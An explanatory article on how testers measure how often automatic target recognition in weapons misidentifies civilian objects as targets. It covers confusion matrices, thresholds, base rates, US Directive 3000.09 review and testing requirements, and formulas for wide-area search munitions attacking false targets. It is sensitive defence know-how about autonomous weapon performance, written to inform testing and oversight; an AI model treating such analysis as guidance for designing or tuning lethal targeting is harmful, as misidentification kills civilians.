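# Testing how often weapons misidentify targets in cluttered combat environments

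## What a target identification error rate is and how it is tested

Automatic target recognition uses software to find military objects in sensor data and sort them into types. The data may come from an infrared camera, a video camera, a laser scanner or a radar. The software may run inside a missile, on a drone, in a tank's sight or on an analyst's computer. Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed a complete system for radar images in 1993, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

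A target recognition system uses sensor data to declare whether an object belongs to a target class, such as tanks or missile launchers. It can overlook a tank, or it can declare a bus to be one. The second error, declaring a non-target to be a target, is a misidentification. The error rate is the number of misidentifications divided by some count of the chances the system had to make them. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how to count those chances and which objects to put in front of the sensor.

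A munition with a single warhead might search 50 square kilometres for one mobile missile launcher and dive on the first object that its software declares to be a launcher. This example is based on *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002). The paper's main calculation has one unnamed target in an area of that size, and the launcher comes from a later comparison. Such a weapon is unusual because every attack destroys the munition doing the searching. If it dives on a fuel truck in the first kilometre, it may kill the driver, and it never finds the launcher.

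### From sensor to attack

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the usual processing steps in target acquisition software. The software first cleans up the image by removing noise, steadying the picture and correcting dead pixels. It then looks for patches that are moving or otherwise out of place, and measures features of each patch such as its shape and spectrum. It compares those features with stored models of targets to assign progressively finer labels. Classification separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition separates trucks from tanks, and identification separates an American M1 tank from a Russian T-72. In a weapon, these steps are followed by guidance, impact and warhead detonation, each of which can also fail.

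The terms "detection" and "identification" mean different things in different tests. Early papers on radar images often used "detection" for the first quick pass alone, as Zhou and colleagues explain, while current ones usually include the removal of false alarms. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a programme that counted people on foot as "identified" once the software had determined that they were carrying large weapons rather than lumber or farm tools. At the gate of a military base, identification might mean determining who a person is from their face. A 90 per cent identification rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester has recorded which labels the software could choose from.

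The first pass is meant to keep anything suspicious, so a fuel truck that gets through it has not yet been misidentified. The error occurs later, if the software labels the truck a target instead of rejecting it. This depends a good deal on which labels are available. In the model that Jacques describes, software with templates only for its targets can label a truck "launcher" or "clutter", but not "truck". Adding a template for a common civilian vehicle gives the software another possible label. Mistaking one valid target for another, such as an enemy launcher for an enemy tank, does not count as a false attack in that model, though it would lower an identification score.

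Testers can also make a system look more accurate than it is by scoring only the last stage, classification. If the first stage passes along only strong, clear targets, the classifier's accuracy looks high because those targets are easy to identify. A useful score for a weapon covers all the stages together.

### The two errors

Engineers record the outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix. In its simplest form it has four cells:

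| | Object is a launcher | Object is a false target |
|---|---|---|
| **Software declares a launcher** | Correct report | Misidentification |
| **Software declares no launcher** | Missed target | Correct rejection |

A false target is any object the software could mistake for a real target, such as a civilian truck, a wreck or a decoy. Dividing each cell by its column total turns the counts into probabilities. The top left cell becomes the correct report probability, which is the chance that the software declares a target when it encounters a real one. The top right cell becomes the false report probability, which is the chance that it declares a target when it encounters a false one. Each column adds up to one because the software must make a declaration about every object it encounters.

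Suppose testers show the software 100 launchers and 200 trucks of similar size, and it declares 80 of the launchers and 20 of the trucks to be launchers. The correct report probability is 0.8 and the false report probability is 0.1. A commander might prefer to know what share of the declarations was right. In this test, that share is also 80 out of 100. If the testers had used 2,000 trucks and the software had misidentified the same fraction of them, it would have been 80 out of 280.

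Jacques recommends adding separate columns to the matrix for different kinds of non-target, partly because they let an analyst estimate the expected damage to civilian vehicles. A single column of "false targets" doesn't show which objects the software misidentifies.

### Moving the threshold

The software typically scores each object on how closely it resembles a target, and declares it a target if the score is above a threshold set by the designers. Launchers tend to score high and trucks low, but their scores overlap. A launcher under netting may well score below an unobscured fuel truck, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. Raising the threshold reduces the number of trucks misidentified as launchers but misses more launchers, and lowering it does the reverse.

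If the result of 80 launchers and 20 trucks came from a middle setting, a stricter setting might declare 60 launchers and 4 trucks to be launchers, and a looser one 95 launchers and 80 trucks. These results can be plotted on a graph with the probability of a false report along the bottom and the probability of a correct report up the side. From strictest to loosest, the points are (0.02, 0.60), (0.10, 0.80) and (0.40, 0.95). The line through them is a receiver operating characteristic curve, a tool that dates from radar work in the 1950s. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the software declares nothing, climbs steeply, then flattens towards the top right corner, where it declares everything. Perfect software would produce a line straight up the left side and along the top, while software that cannot tell launchers from trucks would produce a diagonal between the two corners.

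In the laboratory procedure that Ratches describes, testers run the software on a set of images and sort all its declarations from most to least confident. They then work down the list, drawing a curve that moves up for each declaration that matches a real target and to the right for each false alarm.

A detection rate quoted alone is nearly worthless because, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, anyone can reach 100 per cent by declaring a target at every pixel. Summaries of the whole curve of detection rate against false alarm rate can also mislead. Two curves with quite different shapes may enclose the same area, and where curves cross, the software that is better at low false alarm rates is worse at high ones. For a munition that attacks on its own declaration, performance at the lowest false alarm rates matters most. An aid to a human operator can tolerate more false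 alarms, but only up to a point. Ratches wrote in 2011 that false alarms in ground combat scenes could be frequent enough for the operator to switch the aid off.

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many missed launchers to accept to avoid wrongly attacking one truck, and that decision can't be read off the curve. According to the textbook chapter, a threshold chosen on one set of data is also not guaranteed to produce the same error rates on new data.

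### Clutter, ground truth and data

Clutter is anything in a scene that resembles a target but is not one. It may be natural or man-made, and some of it is short-lived, like a hot patch of ground in an infrared image. Nobody has a good scale for measuring clutter. An algorithm that measured it would have to tell targets from non-targets, so it would itself be a target recognition system, and a scene that is hard for one system may be easy for another. Ratches also observes that the clutter that hides a vehicle differs from the clutter that hides a person. A description such as "tested in medium clutter" is therefore subjective, and a list of the objects in the scene is more informative.

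To score a declaration, testers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the object was. On a test site, they can record where each target vehicle stood by fitting it with a satellite positioning transponder. An analyst still has to mark the vehicle in the image, where exhaust may have warmed the ground beside it and dust may cover half of it. Objects that testers did not place are harder to label. A vehicle on the road outside the base, for example, might be a real military truck. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to label an area nearly as large as Connecticut, which the chapter calls unfeasible.

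The error rate also depends on the scoring rules. In video, one rock can set off 30 false alarms a second, and testers must decide whether to count that as one error or 30. They must also decide whether to treat the civilian version of a military truck as a correct detection, a false alarm, or a "don't care" object that has no effect on the score. They need the "don't care" class for things like calibration boards, but if they put civilian trucks in it, the results will leave out any misidentification of those trucks.

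Developers build the software from training data and test it on separate examples, called test data. If the two overlap, the test partly measures how well the software remembers its training examples. Testing repeatedly on the same set also makes the results less reliable, because developers learn what the set contains. Even when the training and test data are separate, the result has firm statistical backing only if both are random samples from the same population, which is unlikely in war. According to Ratches, developers and government evaluators usually argue over whether a data set represents the intended battlefield. The best-known public set of radar images, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and covers ten types of vehicle. Recent methods score almost perfectly on it, but Zhou and colleagues caution that its limited scenes and conditions may not reflect real use.

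### Kinds of test

Testers collect error rates in several settings, and as a rule the more realistic the setting, the fewer trials they can afford.

In a laboratory test, testers feed recorded images to the software. They can run thousands of images and repeat the run exactly after each change, but they learn only about the conditions in the recordings. Laboratory tests miss small details, and the textbook chapter mentions aircraft vibration and dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor as examples.

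In a captive flight test, an aircraft carries the sensor and its software over the test area without releasing anything. The software runs as it would in an attack and records what it would have struck. This is the most productive setting for testing the launcher-hunting munition, because one flight can pass many objects and a false declaration doesn't end the search or kill anyone. Jacques would use captive flights to fill in the confusion matrix, including how the probabilities change with the angle of view.

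In a range trial, testers release the weapon against vehicles on military land. This also tests guidance and the warhead, but each release of a single-use munition yields at most one attack. Trials are expensive because they require flight hours, a rented site, foreign vehicles and drivers.

Developmental and operational tests differ in purpose. Engineers run developmental tests during design, in any of these settings, to find faults and check the system against its specification. They can repeat a pass with one thing changed to find out why the software failed. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a production-like system under realistic conditions, ideally against an opponent who hides and deceives. This gives an error rate closer to the one in actual use, but usually from far fewer encounters.

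### Who selects the target

The consequences of a misidentification depend on who or what acts on it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can begin an engagement without a person's consent, although a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model. The launcher-hunting munition is autonomous because its operator chooses only a type of object and an area, and the software selects the individual target.

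Other systems only nominate targets for a person to approve or reject. If the nominating software is part of a weapon system and the operator makes the decision, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system.

According to the Congressional Research Service, these definitions depend on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. The same machine can therefore change category with its orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The wording of the definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum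 of 5 June 2026 tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A false report from an autonomous munition results in an attack. When a system only nominates targets for a person to approve, the number of wrong attacks also depends on how often that person catches the mistake, which no test of the software alone can measure.

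### The same munition somewhere else

Jacques separates the false report probability, which describes the weapon's sensor and software, from the number of false targets per square kilometre, which depends on what the munition is looking for and where. A search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command van around a highway intersection.

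The split is useful but imperfect, as another example in the same paper shows. The software reports three kinds of non-target as targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, and these kinds make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the objects in the area. The average false report probability is 10 per cent. In an area where the most confusing kind makes up 60 per cent of the objects and the least confusing kind 30 per cent, the average rises to 14.5 per cent with the same software.

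That calculation also assumes that each kind of object will keep causing false reports at the same rate, which is optimistic. Ratches describes every receiver operating characteristic curve as unique to its processor, scene, training set and test set, and warns that a change in the target's condition or the background can change what the software declares. A false report probability of 0.1 measured on a desert range is evidence only for that range, those vehicles and that threshold. If the next 50 square kilometres are farmland with grain trucks and fuel tankers on the roads, someone has to measure the rate again or give good reasons for expecting it to hold.

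## What United States rules require before fielding

An American programme would have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, before it could field the launcher-hunting munition. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not mines, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, annotates the new text and marks the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The 2023 text appears to be still in force, although President Trump has ordered a rewrite.

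### Tests against an adaptive adversary

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specification and suit their purpose, and the weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. The aim is a weapon that will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

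An adaptive adversary learns how the weapon works and changes its behaviour. A launcher crew who discover that the software looks for a long hull with a warm engine at one end can hide the hull under netting, or park a plywood launcher with a heater inside near a village. A test with every launcher in the open would not meet the clause. The directive's definition of "failure" also covers failures caused by decoys, spoofing and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a programme can't exclude an attack on a decoy just because the enemy caused the mistake. The directive does not specify how many decoys to use or how long the people playing the enemy should have to adapt.

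Section 3 also requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour, to attack the system's computers repeatedly, and to confirm that developers can reprogram its algorithms quickly with new data. If the munition confuses milk tankers with launchers, developers can then correct it, but the corrected software may misidentify something else. The directive therefore calls for further tests of any changes made after the initial operational test.

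The 2012 version of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement". The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But the directive doesn't specify the highest tolerable error rate or how confident testers must be that the true rate is lower, and they need both figures to apply the requirement.

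A requirement added in 2023 limits the harm from errors without making them less likely. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Scharre interprets this as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits on time or geography. A munition confined to a smaller area will encounter fewer trucks that it could attack by mistake.

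### The two senior reviews

Unless it falls into an exempt category, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The Department of Defense gives them a list of things to verify at each review, and the main items are these:

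| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and intended use account for them | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that developers can reprogram the system quickly |
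| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

At both reviews, the testing has to match the possible consequences of an "unintended engagement", which means force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An example is the munition diving on a fuel truck. If a system nominates the same truck and the operator rejects it, the software has misidentified the truck, but no unintended engagement has occurred. A programme can therefore meet the directive's aims with fairly poor software if the operators reliably catch its mistakes.

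The officials consider the question about risks to non-targets at the first review, when there may be no finished weapon to test. They have to judge from the design and the planned use, such as a software template for civilian trucks or orders to keep the munition away from highways. The fielding list does not repeat the question, although by then testers could answer it with measurements. The list requires only that they have assessed the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness. A test result showing a false report probability of 0.1 would satisfy that item as well as one showing 0.001. The three officials decide whether the figure is good enough.

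An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. For example, a munition approved for desert use might need new approval for farmland. Scharre considers this requirement one of the more important additions of 2023. Whether a change requires new reviews depends on the word "substantially", which the directive does not define. Retraining the software on new images can change which trucks it misidentifies, even if the targets, mission and sensor stay the same.

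### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four categories of weapon do not need the senior reviews. The first and broadest is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, including those that nominate targets for an operator. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and the third is operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons in these two categories may select only equipment as targets, not people. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

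The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Under the 2012 rules, Scharre explains, a supervised defensive weapon qualified only if people were in the same place and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version dropped that condition, so the Pentagon can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's ship-based combat system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

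An exempt weapon still has to pass the tests in Section 3, but the three officials do not have to examine the results. This matters most for systems that only nominate targets. The exemption makes sense if operators catch most of the software's mistakes, but nobody outside the normal acquisition process has to check that they do. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category.

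In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. The waiver clause covers the reviews but does not mention Section 3, so on a plain reading the weapon still needs testing. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

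Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 revision thought it made the review process clearer without putting major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant as a green light for commanders and project managers, who would now know which steps to follow.

### No number for an acceptable error rate

The directive sets no maximum false report probability or limit on any other error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as "reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets. It does not specify what level is acceptable.

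At the Department of Defense, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". This duty was new in 2023, according to Scharre, who expected it to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. The director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic operational tests, and the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer issues guidance on testing AI.

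The same under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. Target recognition software in modern weapons usually does use AI, and for parts that do, the two officials must turn the department's AI ethical principles into testable requirements. The principle closest to misidentification is reliability, which requires AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them, but it does not set a numerical standard either.

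There is a good argument for setting a separate limit on misidentification for each weapon and area of use, because a ship's defensive gun and a munition searching farmland encounter different objects, and their mistakes have different consequences. Unless a programme writes its limit down before the test, it can decide afterwards that whatever rate it measured was acceptable. If testers found that the munition misidentified 20 of 200 trucks, they could not tell from the directive whether the munition had passed.

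Britain also uses a general standard for human control, "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes from the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024. The NATO equivalent is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", these standards describe the people in charge of the weapon, and a tester cannot derive an error limit from them.

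### What the testing guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) offers more practical help. It is written mainly for government test teams that work independently of the developers, and it recommends methods without assigning duties. It does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only nominates targets on an analyst's screen.

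Its list of common problems includes requirements that are vague, subjective or impossible to test, and "black box" software whose performance is unknown in any situation testers have not tried. One method it recommends for such problems is the assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For the munition, the claim might be that it will attack no more than one civilian vehicle per 1,000 square kilometres searched in a given region. The argument would need a measured false report probability for each common kind of truck, a count of the trucks in the region, and reasons to think that the trucks in the test resemble them. A reviewer can challenge each step. If nobody has counted the trucks, the gap is easy to see, whereas it would not be visible in a report that gave only a false report probability. An assurance case still depends on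 the quality of its data, and the people who write it have an interest in making it persuasive.

In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They might load a flatbed truck with pipes, park it at different angles and keep adjusting it until the software classifies it as a launcher. This works well for finding weaknesses but is a poor measure of the error rate. If the software misidentifies 15 of 20 such trucks, it will not necessarily misidentify 75 per cent of ordinary trucks, because the testers went looking for the worst cases. A low error rate on ordinary trucks is also little evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy trying just as hard to fool it. Testers should report the two results separately.

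The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, which usually means a separate monitor that checks the system while it operates and switches it to a safe behaviour if it breaks a limit. Such a monitor could stop the munition from leaving its search area or from attacking when the sensor image is too poor. It helps less when the software classifies a clearly visible fuel truck as a launcher with high confidence. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to identify the truck independently, so it would need its own test for misidentification.

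For operational tests, the Pentagon issued a separate manual in December 2024, DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### Who checks the tests

The armed services and defence agencies test their own weapons. Above them in the Department of Defense, the under secretary for research and engineering evaluates developmental testing. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others designated for its oversight, and evaluates whether those tests were rigorous and realistic enough. The office may therefore never review a cheap drone bought outside the major programmes, although Section 3 still applies to that drone.

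The office now has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by another two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

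The directive's requirements still stand, but these cuts could well affect how carefully anyone checks that they are met. An outside evaluator has to review the list of test objects, ask why it includes no civilian tankers, and sometimes insist on another week at the range. With fewer evaluators, the service that wants the weapon makes more of these judgements itself.

### Revision and legislation in 2026

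The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. This put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there were no news reports of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

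The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, some of which may stay classified. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The directive's reliability principle covers only defined uses, so if the Pentagon applied the memorandum's definition to weapons, testers would also have to try the munition in places its designers had not planned for.

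Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum came out. He warned that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents to make the United States lose access to foreign bases. He asked how the new directive would prevent such incidents, and whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during testing.

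Congress may put some of the testing rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which would write the directive's review process into statute and specify criteria for testing, Arms Control Today reported. The draft would require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Those records would help testers find out why the software had misidentified a truck as a launcher. The draft would also create a repository of incidents and make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. As of the magazine's July/August issue, the draft had passed only the committee and still needed approval from both the Senate and the House to become law.

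## How base rates and scene density decide the error measure

Directive 3000.09 leaves each programme to set its own limit on misidentification, and the programme must first decide which error rate to limit. Suppose testers show target recognition software 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are trucks. The software declares 95 of the launchers and 495 of the trucks to be launchers. It classifies 95 per cent of the objects correctly and misidentifies only 5 per cent of the trucks, yet 84 per cent of the objects it declares to be launchers are trucks.

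A test report could give the "false alarm rate" as either 5 or 84 per cent, depending on the definition. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) lists published papers that use each definition, and others that use the term for the share of real cases the software missed. In an article for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research non-profit that advises the Pentagon, Cazares reports the same problem in defence documents (*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, 2017). A requirement should therefore state which errors to count and what total to divide them by.

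Cazares sorts the measures by who needs them. Developers want to know how the software treats each kind of object, so they use the correct report probability and the false report probability. Operators see only what the software declares, so they need the precision, which is the share of declarations that are correct. In the example above, it is 16 per cent. The table adds the measures that matter when software searches an area.

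| Measure | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all objects did the software sort correctly? | Developers, as a rough check on a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets |
| False report probability | What share of the false targets did it declare to be targets? | Developers comparing versions of the software |
| Precision | What share of its declarations were right? | Operators approving or rejecting nominations |
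| False alarms per hour or per square kilometre | How many wrong declarations will a mission produce? | Commanders deciding how many operators to assign |
| False target attack rate | How many attacks on false targets should planners expect per square kilometre searched? | Planners deciding where to release an autonomous munition |

Accuracy is the least useful of these. Software that never declared anything would miss all 100 launchers and still score 99 per cent.

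### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all the objects encountered that are targets. If b is the base rate, C the correct report probability and F the false report probability, then:

precision = bC / (bC + (1 − b)F)

Precision is the share of objects declared to be targets that are targets. Suppose the software correctly declares 95 per cent of targets and wrongly declares 5 per cent of other objects to be targets. Its precision is 95 per cent when half the objects are targets, but about 16 per cent when 1 per cent are. Its accuracy, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 95 per cent in both cases.

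Low precision matters in practice because operators start to ignore alarms that are often false. Cazares recounts press reports of a 1987 attack that killed 37 sailors on an American warship off Bahrain. Someone on board had switched off an audible alarm because it beeped so often, and the radar operator was looking away when the display flashed a warning of an incoming Iraqi jet.

Testers can also rearrange the formula to find how low the false report probability must be. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) does this for software that looks for damaged buildings in a city. If 5 per cent of the buildings are damaged and the software finds all of them, it must wrongly flag fewer than 0.58 per cent of the sound ones to reach 90 per cent precision. If launchers make up 1 per cent of the objects and the software reports 95 per cent of them, the limit for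 the same precision is about 0.11 per cent. At that rate, a test with 200 trucks would probably produce no errors, so it could hardly show whether the software met the limit.

The formula is old, but people rarely get to check it against a real detector, because they seldom know which detections were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of American share index futures as a sign of a major economic announcement, and official calendars supplied the ground truth. They ran it on three sets of dates:

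| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the first two results would have given an expected precision of 95.5 per cent on the third set, while the formula gave 17.7 per cent. That success slightly overstates the formula's predictive ability, because Huang and colleagues used the correct report probability measured on the third set. By their counts, this probability was about 90 per cent on Federal Reserve dates and only about two thirds on the others, so this supposedly stable property of the detector had also changed.

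The detector had a false report probability of about 36 per cent. The Federal Reserve dates could not have shown this, since each had a real announcement. A range trial with 40 launchers and two trucks has nearly the same weakness. Almost any software will achieve high precision in it, and it provides very little evidence about false reports.

In combat, the base rate of hostile targets can be far below 1 per cent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, but in two incidents they also fired at coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were therefore mistaken, although it made only one mistaken engagement for roughly every 20,000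 friendly sorties. With so few engagements, the share that were mistaken has wide confidence bounds. The rate per sortie depends on what counts as a chance to make a mistake. Some 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, so the board put the possible observations in the millions.

A test doesn't have to match the battlefield's base rate, which would mean showing the software thousands of trucks for every few launchers. Cazares suggests using equal numbers of targets and non-targets to measure C and F, then calculating precision with a realistic base rate. This is efficient, but it works only if the non-targets in the test resemble those in the field. An even split also provides fewer non-targets for estimating F, which is a problem when F has to be very small.

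### Errors per hour and per square kilometre

Testers have to count the non-targets that the software correctly left alone to calculate a false report probability. Cazares points out that they can't do this when the software searches a continuous stream of data. A bomb detector driving along a road correctly reports nothing at most places, but the number of those places depends on whether testers divide the road into ten-metre or one-centimetre sections. Testers can still count the false alarms and divide by the hours, kilometres or square kilometres searched.

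An operator's workload depends on the number of alarms per hour, which doubles if the aircraft flies twice as fast over the same countryside and recognises objects equally well. The danger to people on the ground depends more on how many wrong declarations the software makes per square kilometre.

For an autonomous munition, Jacques calculates the false target attack rate, a, by multiplying the false target density, d, by the false report probability:

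a = dF

If an area has one false target per square kilometre and the software misidentifies 1 per cent of them, a munition that kept flying, as it does in a captive flight test, would declare false targets at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre.

Multiplying the density of false targets by the probability of a false report is safe only if both numbers use the same definition of a false target. Suppose an area has one truck and nine sheds per square kilometre, and the software misidentifies 10 per cent of trucks but no sheds. A tester who counts only trucks gets a density of 1 and a false report probability of 10 per cent. A tester who also counts sheds gets a density of 10 and a probability of 1 per cent. Both calculate a rate of 0.1 false reports per square kilometre. But if the range team includes sheds and reports 1 per cent, while the intelligence staff count only trucks and report a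 density of 1, the calculated rate is ten times too low.

### A munition with one warhead

The launcher-hunting munition may dive on something else in its 50 square kilometres before it reaches the launcher. Jacques assumes that false targets lie scattered at random, which makes the chance of searching an area x without a false attack e^(−ax), where e is about 2.718. The launcher is equally likely to be anywhere, so the munition may have to search any amount from nothing to the whole area, A, before reaching it. Averaging over those possibilities gives:

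chance of reaching the launcher = (1 − e^(−aA)) / (aA)

The munition must also recognise the launcher when it gets there, so the chance of attacking it is this figure multiplied by C. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, add the chance of attacking a false target:

chance of a false attack = 1 − chance of attacking the launcher − (1 − C)e^(−aA)

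The last term is the chance that the munition completes the search without attacking anything, which happens if it misses the launcher and makes no false declaration. Alpha stands for the attack rate in the first paper and for the false target density in the second.

The table applies these formulas to software that correctly reports 80 per cent of launchers and misidentifies 1 per cent of false targets:

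| False targets per km² | Attacks the launcher | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.84 | less than 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | close to 0 |

The software is the same in every row. It might make a useful weapon in open desert, but on the edge of a town with 100 truck-sized objects per square kilometre, it would almost always attack the wrong thing. To match the second row's results there, developers would have to cut the false report probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Jacques found that for a search of this size, mission success starts to fall rapidly once the attack rate passes 0.01 per square kilometre, the rate in the second row.

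These chances differ from the precision that testers would measure in a captive flight. With one false target per square kilometre, each captive flight over the whole area should produce an average of 0.8 correct declarations and 0.5 false ones, a precision of 62 per cent. A live munition stops at its first attack, and 72 per cent of its attacks would be on the launcher. Captive flight precision falls to 50 per cent at 1.6 false targets per square kilometre, where correct and false declarations are equally common. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to systems that flag suspects in a large population, where flags become nearly meaningless once false ones far outnumber correct ones.

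### Limiting the chance of a false attack

Kish and colleagues work out how many attacks on targets a planner gives up by raising the threshold to limit false attacks. Their example assumes a receiver operating characteristic curve and an area with 25 expected false targets. With no limit on false attacks, the best threshold gives a 0.535 chance of attacking the target and a 0.318 chance of attacking a false one. If the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 0.2, the chance of attacking the target falls to 0.483. Over 100 missions, the planner would give up about 5 attacks on targets to avoid about 12 on false targets.

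In another of their examples, the planner knows roughly where the target is, and the munition spirals outwards from the estimated position to ten times the standard deviation of the position error. It has almost certainly passed the target long before the end, but it keeps searching and encountering false targets. Holding false attacks to the same limit of 0.2 with a fixed threshold cuts the chance of attacking the target from 0.615 to 0.057.

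Most of that loss comes from the size of the search area. If the munition stops at a fifth of the distance and correctly reports 70 per cent of targets, the same formulas give a 0.54 chance of attacking the target and a 0.19 chance of a false attack. This supports the directive's limits on time and area, and a commander who can shrink the search area may gain more from that than from better software.

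Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during flight. With no limit on false attacks, the best strategy, which they call "go for broke", is to become less selective towards the end, because an unused munition is wasted. Changing the threshold improves the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 per cent in the example with 25 false targets. It also complicates testing, because the false report probability depends on how long the munition has flown. A test at the opening threshold would miss the period when the munition is most likely to attack a truck.

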